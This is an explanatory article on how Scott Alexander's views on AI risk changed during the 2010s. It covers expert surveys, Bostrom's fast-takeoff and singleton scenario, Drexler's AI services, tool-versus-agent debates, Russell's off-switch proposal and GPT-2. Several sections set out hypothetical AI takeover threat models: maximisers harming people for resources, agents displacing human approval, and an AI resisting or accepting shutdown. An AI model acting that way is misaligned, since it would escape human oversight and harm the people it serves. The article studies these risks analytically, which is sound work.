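# Scott Alexander's January 2020 review of how his views on AI risk changed in the 2010s

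## What the post says about AI, and the effort to have AI risk taken seriously (2007 to 2017)

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. His essays cover medicine, psychology, politics and philosophy. Many of his readers belong to the rationalist community, a loose group of writers and readers that formed in the late 2000s around the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong, and later around Slate Star Codex too. That community was early to take up AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction. People usually had in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks.

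On 8 January 2020, Alexander reviewed ten years of his own thinking in *What Intellectual Progress Did I Make In The 2010s?* The post covers about twenty subjects, including antidepressants, diet, willpower, the placebo effect and birth order. He put predictive coding first, the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. He discusses AI in part of one paragraph about threats to humanity's survival.

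### The claims about AI

The paragraph is dense, and most of its sentences lean on an older post. Taken apart, it comes to this:

- When the decade began, people were "pooh-poohing" AI risk.
- A "large-scale effort to turn the tide" followed. Alexander counted his own *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, from May 2015, as part of it.
- By the end of the decade more people accepted AI risk as an important concern.
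- Deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had made things look "a little different". Different, that is, from the scenario of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI agent (an AI that pursues goals by choosing its own actions) improves itself quickly and gains decisive power.
- Alexander had moved a little, "though not completely", towards futures without a singleton, a single AI or AI-controlling group with no serious rival. He had also moved a little towards a slower takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.
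- These shifts, plus the greater effort going into the problem, gave him a little more optimism than he had in 2010. He added that some smart people disagreed with him.

These steps are small, as he said himself. Near the end of the post he listed the subjects on which he had nearly reversed his views: birth order, preschool, psychedelic insight and the rate of scientific progress. AI is not on that list, nor is it one of the three big questions he said he had resolved. Two of those three do come from the paragraph that discusses AI: why we see no aliens, and how animals' intelligence relates to their neurons. He reached his answer to the second partly through AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

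The body of the post never mentions GPT-2, though descriptions of the post sometimes say it discusses the model. GPT-2 is a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text) that OpenAI released in 2019.

### The fear he dropped

Alexander contrasted his growing worry about AI with his fading worry about the Great Filter, which had concerned him at the start of the decade. The Great Filter is whatever step stops dead matter from becoming a visible spacefaring civilisation. The sky looks empty, so something must keep nearly all of it from getting that far. If that step comes after the stage humanity has reached, our prospects are poor.

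In *Don't fear the Filter* (2014) he told readers to stop worrying about the Great Filter. A filter that explains why we see no aliens has to stop almost every civilisation, and global warming might ruin a great many but not 999,999,999 in every billion. He also thought hostile AI a weak candidate, because it is hard to believe that almost every advanced civilisation would end that way. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, gives a neater reason, which is that an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would itself be visible. By this argument, the more one fears a filter ahead, the less one should fear an expanding AI, and vice versa, so giving up the first of the two worries in Alexander's paragraph allows for more of the second.

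Alexander believed that a later paper, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), had proved his advice right. He gave its authors as "Sandler, Drexler, and Ord", but the first is Anders Sandberg. The second is Eric Drexler, whose argument about AI services (AIs that perform bounded tasks on request) Alexander cites a few lines later. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord criticised the habit of estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying best guesses together. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to the average, 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilisations, with almost no chance of holding none. If each factor is drawn at random instead, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to shrink the whole product.

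Using their own estimates of what science does and doesn't know, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, before taking into account that we see no sign of aliens. The largest uncertainty by far is how often life starts at all, so the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare and only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. This second conclusion supports Alexander's advice, but for a different reason than the one he gave. In 2014 he argued that the proposed filters were not thorough enough. Sandberg and colleagues mention that point in passing, but their main result is that there was never much of a puzzle that a future filter was needed to explain.

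Robert Jones, a commenter under the Slate Star Codex post, thought the paper should not have changed anyone's mind. He argued that anyone who took the paradox seriously must have believed that every factor had some lower limit above zero, a belief that averaging over uncertainty would not change. If people had instead confused the product of the expectations with the expectation of the product, he found that "a bit depressing".

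The first half of this is logically fair, but it assumes that people had good grounds for their lower limits. Sandberg and his co-authors spend much of the paper arguing that nobody has such grounds for the origin of life, and they let its rate range over some 200 orders of magnitude. The second half isn't quite right. When the factors are independent, the two quantities Jones mentions are equal, and the toy galaxy holds 100 civilisations on average under either method. The error is to treat that average as typical, when a few very crowded galaxies pull it up.

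### Who believes this?

Alexander wrote in 2015 that he had become interested in AI risk around 2007, when the usual response was to come back once somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said publicly that they were worried, the response became that a few academics and businesspeople might believe such things, but the experts who actually build AI never would. *Popular Science* and others ran articles making this argument, and Alexander complained that they kept quoting the same handful of researchers, chiefly Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun.

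*AI Researchers On AI Risk* was his counter-list. Everyone on it had to work in AI or machine learning, and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a large company. They also had to have made several strong statements supporting "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the point at which self-improving machines far surpass human abilities.

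Twelve people qualified. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, compared controlling AI to containing a fusion reaction, and reported that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the issue seriously. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, thought it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario", though he expected the early stages to be safe and a good time to experiment. Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, with serious risks from then on. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), warned that superintelligent machines kept as slaves would become adversaries.

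The list is strong, but the "and/or" in its criteria let people qualify without meeting all of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec is on it because he predicted that machines would surpass us by 2050, but he welcomed the prospect and regarded intelligent robots as our heirs. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, took the singularity very seriously but mostly declined to say whether it would be good or bad. Two of the twelve, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, were dead. The list shows that eminent researchers thought superintelligence possible and perhaps near, though fewer of them had said that it might kill everyone.

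### The survey behind the argument

Alexander added a survey because a list of names is little evidence of what a whole field thinks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes how the survey was run, though the results were already out in 2014, the date Alexander gives. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also asked how likely superintelligence was within thirty years of that, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity.

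| Group | Replies | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
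| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Alexander reported the bottom row but misread one cell. He wrote that on average "75% believe" superintelligence will follow within thirty years, which implies that three in four researchers expected this. The 75% is the median probability respondents gave.

The bottom row also depends heavily on who answered. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and one group had come together because its members wanted to build general AI. Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller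 and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied, to see whether they were more sceptical, but got three more answers, which is too few to tell.

Alexander acknowledged the risk of sampling bias, and he concluded only that most AI researchers see a good chance of having to worry about this within a generation or two. The responses of the most-cited authors alone would nearly support that conclusion. They gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050 and even odds of superintelligence within thirty years after that. They thought a sudden takeoff was much less likely, with a median estimate of 5% for superintelligence within two years of human-level machines.

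### Believers, sceptics and bans

Alexander then argued that the two sides barely disagreed. As he read them, the sceptics kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to it, and that "if you start demanding bans on AI research then you are an idiot." He wrote that he and the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed wholeheartedly with both points; calls for bans came later.

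Alexander's evidence that the worriers and the sceptics agreed comes partly from forecasts. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, then the outgoing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation working on the problem, both expected human-level AI later than the surveyed researchers did, so their worry did not come from expecting it sooner. The rest of the evidence comes from statements by sceptics. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said that even a very unlikely and distant risk deserved thought and precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that the stakes justified some investment even if the chance was small. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem and wanted nobody to panic.

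Alexander was probably right about the wording, but "a few bright people should start" is a low bar, and LeCun had added that there was quite a bit of time. Alexander himself conceded "very serious differences of opinion" about urgency, which is a large thing for the agreement to leave out. These differences came down to whether AI might take off so fast that the work had to be done beforehand, a possibility he doubted most researchers had understood.

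Harald K soon raised another objection in the comments. He said that a surprising number of astrophysicists believe in past or present microbes on Mars, presumably because people who find the idea exciting go into the field, and that the same may be true of AI researchers who believe in superintelligence. One reader saw this as the next excuse in the sequence Alexander had described: first only cranks believed it, then only outsiders, and now only the wrong sort of expert.

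Alexander replied that he could accept the point as long as it did not come from people who also dismissed outsiders as ignorant, since the two rules together exclude everybody. Another commenter, Steve Johnson, answered that both could be true, with outsiders ignorant and insiders biased. Johnson had the better argument. Alexander's reply is a fair objection to an opponent who keeps changing their objection, but it gives no reason to think the researchers are unbiased.

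### Had acceptance really grown?

Better evidence came the next year from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey sent to everyone who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people could not decide whether to reply based on their views. About one in five replied. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be extremely good for humanity and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad (the survey's example was human extinction). Almost half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

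The survey also asked respondents about Russell's argument. About 70% called the problem he described at least moderately important, but only about 8% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in the field, and 63% thought it less valuable. This is close to Alexander's 2015 view that the disagreement was about when to begin. It also shows that the agreement meant little in practice then, because most of those who accepted the problem wanted to work on something else first.

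Katja Grace, who led the survey at AI Impacts, published the individual answers of 355 researchers that June. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) took the growing collection of quotations from famous people as a sign that worry about AI was "no longer a fringe view", but she thought such collections were a poor guide to how common different views were in the field. She acknowledged that nearly four times as many people had not answered the survey and that their views were unknown.

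Alexander's claim is about a change, but none of this measures one. That would require answers to the same question from similar people around 2010, and the available evidence is patchy. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial, so the worry was not new among researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reported on a survey from late 2019, weeks before Alexander wrote his review. The researchers were still markedly optimistic about how human-level AI would affect society, and their forecasts of progress towards it were much like those of 2016.

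The trend is clearer in funding and institutions. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the yearly budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and more than 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total, though not all of them were necessarily persuaded of the risk, since researchers routinely apply for funding. An open letter that year called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". LeCun signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two other pioneers of deep learning. GiveWell's staff wrote that mainstream computer scientists had paid these risks limited attention before the letter. They were unsure how many signatories meant to endorse the fear of losing control of AI, which was one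 of many items in the accompanying research agenda.

Many sympathetic people remained unconvinced. In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He expected to hear about malaria nets and caged hens but found that most conversations were about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a valuable movement. Alexander wrote one of the replies. In April 2026 Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

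Matthews retracted his dismissal of the idea that AI might soon matter enormously, but he did not say that he should have adopted the campaigners' exact view of the danger, on which they disagreed among themselves. He had reasoned that if the matter were serious, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be acting on it. He now thinks such institutions are bad at prediction or not much interested in it. He is no longer a neutral witness, because he works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, which helped to pay for the 2016 survey. His diagnosis still bears on the 2015 quarrel. If it is right, a list of respectable people was not very good evidence for AI risk, just as the silence of such people was poor evidence against it.

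### Two accounts of how the decade began

In August 2019, five months before his review of the decade, Alexander had told the story differently. His Slate Star Codex post *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, on Drexler's work, opened with the line "Ten years ago, everyone was talking about superintelligence", along with the singularity and the robot apocalypse, and asked what had happened to all that. He answered that the field had matured and now had research centres at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, and companies such as OpenAI. People with competent institutions behind them no longer needed to take their case to the public, and the harm that alarming articles in web magazines did to academic respectability had begun to outweigh their benefits.

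The claims that everyone was talking about superintelligence around 2010 and that people were dismissing it can be reconciled if they describe different groups. People in the rationalist community discussed it constantly, while outsiders usually dismissed it, as Alexander remembered them doing in 2007. As late as 2015, Matthews was startled by the difference when he went from one group to the other in a single weekend.

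That explains most of it, though the talk and the dismissal were never neatly divided between people outside and inside the field. In 2008 and 2009 the main professional association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its members discussed an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, recorded their "overall skepticism", and recommended more research anyway. The 2019 version also seems to get the dates slightly wrong. The loudest public alarm, from Hawking, Musk and Gates, came in the middle of the decade, around the time of Bostrom's book, rather than at the start.

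The two posts agree about the end of the decade, which is the part Alexander's optimism depends on. In 2020 he gave "the increased amount of effort being put into this area" as one of his reasons for hope. The new centres and funding are better evidence of that increase than any survey of opinion.

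## How deep learning changed his picture of advanced AI (2016 to January 2020)

Bostrom's picture is a chain of separate claims, and Alexander came to doubt some of them more than others. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tells the short version. Spelled out a little further, it runs:

1. Somebody builds a machine about as intelligent as a person. It is an agent, and it tries to achieve some goal as fully as it can.
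2. The machine designs a smarter version of itself, which designs a smarter one again.
3. This goes quickly. On Bostrom's scale, which AI Impacts sets out, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.
4. The first AI to go through this leaves every rival behind and becomes a singleton.
5. Its goal isn't one that humans would have chosen, and nobody can stop it.

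Step 5 rests on two premises from a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI. The economist Bryan Caplan answered each premise on the list (Caplan 2016). Yudkowsky's first premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed with that much. The second, instrumental convergence, is that an AI can harm people without hating them. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, which destroys us because it can use our atoms.

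One step can be wrong even if the others are right. If step 3 is wrong, people have time to notice and fix mistakes. If step 4 is wrong, no single mistake decides everything, but the outcome could still be bad. Bostrom wrote a chapter about worlds with several superintelligences, and one of Alexander's commenters found the chapter "rather depressing reading".

### Motives that come from training

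Alexander started with step 1 in *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016), which he labelled "random uninformed speculation". People had worked out Bostrom's picture in the early 2000s, before the recent successes of neural networks. In a network that recognises images, the early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into shapes, and the last layers identify subjects from those shapes. It seemed to him that the brain's sensory areas do much the same. He found it more alarming for machines to beat people at recognising faces than at chess, because evolution had greatly refined people's ability to recognise faces but not their ability to play chess.

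Alexander gave two answers to whether machines that see like us can teach us anything about machines that want things. An engineer would say no, because recognising dogs is a tool, and the part that wants to do something with the dogs will need a new design, probably closer to ordinary programming. A biologist would say that the brain uses similar cells throughout, and that the frontal lobe, which we tend to associate with the will, probably evolved from areas that fish used for perception. On this view, slightly altered neural networks could also supply motives, which would resemble the "vague mishmash of desires" that humans have.

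This gave Alexander two hopes. The first was that an AI might learn "good" and "bad" from examples, much as he thought people do. A child who hears "bird" applied to a sparrow and a raven, and learns that a bat doesn't count, can soon sort birds without a definition. The second was that an AI that got morality somewhat wrong still might not be a maximiser. People want sex without giving up everything else for it, and an AI that wanted paperclips in that way could produce them well without being a menace.

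Alexander's argument is weakest on the old worry that an AI will learn the wrong lesson. For example, an AI might notice that what makes people happy is usually good, and so inject everyone with heroin. Alexander replied that humans don't work this way, but he admitted "I'm not sure why," and his argument needs that explanation.

In the comments, Yudkowsky accused Alexander of choosing a standard to fit his conclusion. He argued that human common sense looks robust to humans because they use it as the standard, and that a paperclip maximiser would be just as struck by humans' failure to see that a tiny arrangement of iron atoms is obviously a paperclip. He also denied that machine learning showed that tangled motives generalise well, saying that simplicity usually generalises better.

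Another commenter, thepenforests, doubted that the mishmash of desires would last, because an AI able to rewrite itself might notice that its desires conflicted and resolve the conflicts one by one until it became a maximiser. Alexander called this a good point, but hoped that an AI with human values would foresee the problem and wait until it was clever enough to avoid it.

The comparison with the brain also became less convincing. The commenter jonlong, a researcher in the field, pointed out that people settle the details of neural networks by trying them on data. One speech system smoothed the activity of neighbouring units, and its designers credited the auditory cortex, while an image system did the opposite and its designers also credited the brain. Even so, jonlong expected AI to have some animal-like qualities, because anything that perceives and acts well probably has to work on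 similar principles.

Alexander had also been a bit unfair to MIRI, because he took its basic assumption to be that AIs would be purely logical. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that about half its research time went to problems closer to present-day machine learning, and Yudkowsky explained that logic was a simplification for isolating one hard problem at a time. The part of the post that still holds up is its suggestion that an AI's goals, which could still be bad, may emerge from training instead of from a line of code that somebody wrote.

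### How wide is the human range?

Alexander addressed step 3 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Yudkowsky had argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They think of the gap between an average person and Einstein as roughly comparable to that between a mouse and a chimpanzee, but human brains are nearly identical, so the gap between two humans ought to be tiny. By his argument, an AI that took decades to reach the level of an average person might pass Einstein the next day.

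Alexander had found this convincing, and had used the game of Go to illustrate it. Then he read Katja Grace's evidence. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better people. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects similar cases:

| Game | Progress | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion | About 40 years |
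| Go | Across most of the human range | About 25 years |
| Checkers | From a respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Jeopardy! | From a lower-level champion to better than the best | 2 or 3 years |

The Jeopardy! row covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guessed that the full range would have taken at least a decade. Humans also differ a lot on other measures. In a 1957 study, the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst.

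Grace attributed the large differences in performance between nearly identical brains to harmful mutations. You can make a machine worse by breaking a random part without learning much about how hard it was to design or how to improve it. Alexander thought this left too much unexplained. He tried the idea that brains are built for other things and play chess only by clumsy emulation, like a child who is allowed to use a powerful computer only for Minecraft and has to build a calculator out of blocks. That didn't fit self-driving cars, which also remained between the worst and best human drivers, even though our brains handle driving natively.

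He came to take seriously the possibility that the range of human intelligence is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a scale for all animals, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project reaches 20 in five years and keeps gaining four points a year, it reaches the village idiot seven and a half years later and needs another 37 and a half to catch Einstein. He considered this good news, but he was concerned that evolution went from apes to humans in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to scale once the basic method is found. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

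The game evidence counts against a one-day crossing, but it's limited. Most of it is about board games, as AI Impacts admits, and none of it involves an AI that improves itself. One of Alexander's commenters, cnq7, added that old chess programs searched through possible moves, so exponentially faster computers only steadily increased how far ahead they could look. AlphaGo, which used deep learning, made a much larger jump. The slow crossings may therefore have been due to a method that the field was abandoning.

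Alexander's later post on the subject, *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), sits awkwardly with this one. It reports that an animal's intelligence follows the number of neurons in its cortex, or the equivalent part of a bird's brain, surprisingly well. Crows are clever because birds pack up to 200,000 neurons into a milligram of brain, against about 25,000 in humans. For AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), 83 people read anonymous descriptions of how two birds and two primates behave. They judged the pair with more neurons to be the more intelligent, whichever kind of animal it was. (Pilot whales, with perhaps 37 billion cortical neurons to our 15 billion, are a problem.)

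Alexander reasoned that if AI works like animal brains, its ability might grow roughly in line with computing power, which was increasing tenfold every 5 to 12 years. Giraffes have about a tenth as many neurons as humans, so an AI could go from giraffe level to human level in about a decade, which is slower than Yudkowsky's one day but still fast. It would cross the human range faster. In the sample Alexander cited in 2017, the largest brain had 1.4 times the volume of the smallest, and computing power would grow by that factor in one or two years. He warned that size understates how much brains differ. Even so, the two posts he credited with teaching him about human-level intelligence imply quite different lengths of time for an AI to spend at that level.

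### Services instead of agents

Drexler's 200-page report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) changed Alexander's picture the most. In it, Drexler asked what would happen if future AI looked like current AI, only better. Alexander used Google Translate as an example in his Slate Star Codex review of the report. A superintelligent version might handle hundreds of languages and get all the puns, but it would still be a translation app. It wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to become better at translating.

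Drexler imagined many such services, for inventing cars, writing books or planning election campaigns. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas we built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Evolution also had to fit every mental skill into one mind with its own drives, which engineers don't have to copy. This removes the agent from step 1, and having many systems in use makes the singleton of step 4 less likely.

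It also changes step 2. Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes recursive improvement across a distributed system of research and development, which can include a service for developing new services, rather than inside one opaque agent. Improvements could still lead to further improvements, perhaps quickly. Alexander oversimplified this when he wrote that the services "would not self-improve", by which he meant that each would solve particular research problems and people would combine the results.

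Drexler accepted that somebody would eventually build a dangerous agent, "if only for the lulz", as Alexander put it. He hoped that by then people would have superintelligent services to detect it, plan against it and design weapons to fight it. He worried more about ordinary bugs, and about people using services for crime, war or an infinitely addictive Facebook. Alexander connected this with a concern raised by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be better at pursuing clear targets such as profit or clicks than vague ones such as giving users something of real value.

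Alexander had three doubts. The first was about tasks that need general intelligence. Nobody can train a system on thousands of past nuclear attacks, so people planning for one rely on common sense, which they get from knowing a bit about everything. Drexler agreed that we would want AIs with broad knowledge that could learn as they went. He thought these could still be services, but Alexander wasn't sure.

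He also wondered whether agents might be easier to make. AlphaGo became strong by playing against itself, and a general reasoner might be trained similarly in simulated worlds. That seems a little like evolution, which gave us our drives, and it might produce an agent without the designers noticing. Finally, he questioned whether anyone can separate agency from thinking. People choose where to look, which books to read and which part of a problem to try first, and a system that couldn't make such choices might fall behind one that could.

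### Do tools turn into agents?

Some people Alexander sent the review to thought Bostrom had been right all along. Many pointed him to older arguments about "tool AI", an idea associated with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to you but doesn't try to make you take it.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents outcompete such tools for two reasons. First, waiting for human approval puts tools at an economic disadvantage. If a person approving each trade accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed, so a firm that removes the person outcompetes firms that keep one. Second, agents learn better, because the skill of choosing actions also helps a system choose which data to study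 and how long to think. Branwen added a "trivial proof" that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act.

Yudkowsky objected that "just make suggestions" doesn't specify a design. A program has to select its suggestions by some criterion, and the criterion can go wrong in the usual ways. If it proposes a stretch of DNA that will make a cancer-curing protein, nobody can check that by looking. Software also doesn't naturally work by asking permission. A car's software, for example, changes the fuel mix without the driver's approval. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks a tool for the best plan using everything they have, their most useful resource may be the tool itself, so the plan may be to let it act.

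These arguments are good evidence that people will want agents. Branwen's proof is weaker than it looks, because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool and doesn't show which one engineers can build first, or more safely. Drexler's hope of containment depends on strong services coming first. If they come years before strong agents, commercial demand for agents doesn't refute him. But if a system's strength comes from its agency, as Branwen's second argument and Alexander's third doubt suggest, strong services won't come before strong agents.

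Alexander expected eventual pressure to build the agent, and wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. He finished without "much of a conclusion either way", but it bothered him that Drexler's position now seemed like common sense and that none of it had occurred to him when he read Bostrom in 2014. He called this a mistake of creativity and wondered what else he was missing.

### The argument elsewhere

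The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument earlier, in a debate with Yudkowsky about takeoff that began in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson started. Their posts were later collected as a book. Hanson expected many AIs to improve one another across a whole economy, rather than a single AI to race ahead, but he said less about whether they would be agents. Alexander knew of Hanson's argument but said he hadn't linked it to Drexler's idea.

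Christiano (2018) made the best-known case for a slower takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

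Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), and doubling in one year takes 100%. If growth runs at 12%, 16%, 20% and 30% in successive years and then reaches 100%, the takeoff is slow, because output doubles over the first four years. If growth stays at 3% and then jumps to 100%, the takeoff is fast. Without the word "complete", nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles normally falls inside a four-year period in which it also doubles.

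A "slow" takeoff in this sense can still be alarmingly fast. Christiano expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate. Alexander's own phrase in his Slate Star Codex review of the decade, "not-super-fast takeoffs", rules out even less than "slow" does.

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguished six arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, only one of which was the danger of maximisers. The same year, Tom Adamczewski observed in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that the older case had relied on a sudden jump in AI's abilities and that several newer arguments did not.

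None of this means the rationalist community changed its mind. Christiano wrote that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him, and Hanson had been on Christiano's side all along. Yudkowsky didn't change his view either. He later objected that Christiano's framing missed that view, in which growth stays near 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies.

### *Human Compatible*

Alexander's Slate Star Codex review of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which he had promised in the review of the decade, appeared on 30 January 2020. He noted that the word "singleton" isn't in the book's index. Russell doesn't assume a super-fast takeoff either. He argues only that AIs will at some point become smarter than humans if technology keeps advancing, and that this might be worth worrying about. Alexander thought one had to go to great lengths to disagree.

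That makes the book a useful check on his optimism. Russell drops steps 3 and 4 and still finds a serious problem. A machine that pursues the wrong goal is dangerous even if it has rivals and took years to build, and a slower takeoff helps only if people use the extra time to work on the problem.

Russell proposed a way to use it. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), Alexander had described inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches behaviour and works out the values behind it. He saw the obvious difficulty that our values predict our actions less well than we might wish. Russell's version has the machine treat its owner's commands as evidence of what the owner wants, and never as the goal itself. If told to make paperclips, it asks before doing anything drastic. If it starts turning the dog into paperclips and the owner lunges for the off switch,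 it takes this as evidence that it has misunderstood, and lets the owner switch it off.

The difficulty is in the machine's starting assumptions. If a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, a machine whose assumptions rule out that pattern can't learn it, but one that allows for every possible pattern can't learn anything general. Russell conceded that nobody had a working solution, though he thought current ideas in machine learning covered the problem. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring", and also directed readers to Yudkowsky's criticisms of the approach.

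Alexander was less happy with the chapter on present-day misuse. Russell used deepfakes and biased algorithms to make readers feel that AI was already dangerous, and Alexander thought the evidence for some of these alarms was poor. In the last part of the review, he said they differed because he had come to AI risk through people who think up the most extreme scenario possible and back down if it turns out to be wrong, while Russell had come to it through cautious researchers who accept a new idea only when the evidence overwhelms them. Alexander hoped they would meet in the middle and thought they were almost there.

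## GPT-2 and the argument about pattern-matching (from 2019)

Alexander's review of the decade leaves out GPT-2, but he had written about it twice in February 2019 and again on 6 January 2020, two days before the review. His view of GPT-2 depends on predictive coding, the idea he ranked first for the decade. If the brain gets much of its intelligence by learning to predict its next sensory input, a program that learns to predict text might be a crude beginning of the same thing. It would also differ from the beginnings Bostrom and Drexler described, because nobody gave GPT-2 a goal to pursue in the world, yet it could attempt many more tasks than a service built for one job.

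### How GPT-2 worked

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), trained a network with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. The text came from about 8 million web pages that users of Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up. Given the text so far, the network estimates how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each next word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the parameters to make the real next word more probable. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability of a whole text:

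p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

Predicting text can teach a model other tasks because the web is full of examples of them. A news story may quote a politician in French and then give the English, so a model that predicts such stories well has to learn some translation. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on translation, summaries and questions without training it for any of them. On CoQA, a reading test of conversations about a passage, it scored 55 F1, a measure out of 100 of how much its answers overlap with people's. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without training on the more than 127,000 examples provided with the test.

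Accuracy on a test of guessing the last word of a long passage rose with model size, from 46% for the smallest of four models to 63% for GPT-2, which was 13 times as big. Even GPT-2 had not learned everything it could have from its training text, which suggested that a bigger model would do better.

### Prediction, dreams and plagiarism

Alexander's first post, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (18 February 2019), starts from the claim that nobody can model language without modelling the world. When OpenAI gave GPT-2 a sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs, it continued with Aragorn, Rivendell and the Ring, though it was inconsistent about whether there were one or two Rings. Alexander thought that the brain learns in much the same way. A person trying to predict a chirping noise may arrive at the concept of a bird, which then helps to predict wings, and sudden silence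 if someone shoots an arrow at it. A system that predicts can also produce output by running its predictions forward, and he believed that people speak and write this way.

He thought the muddled battle read like a dream for the same reason. A waking brain keeps correcting its predictions against the senses, but a dreaming brain predicts without that correction, as GPT-2 does once the prompt ends. He described a neuroscience theory of why this should produce dream logic, but admitted that he didn't understand it. His simpler guess was that bad prediction machines just sound like this.

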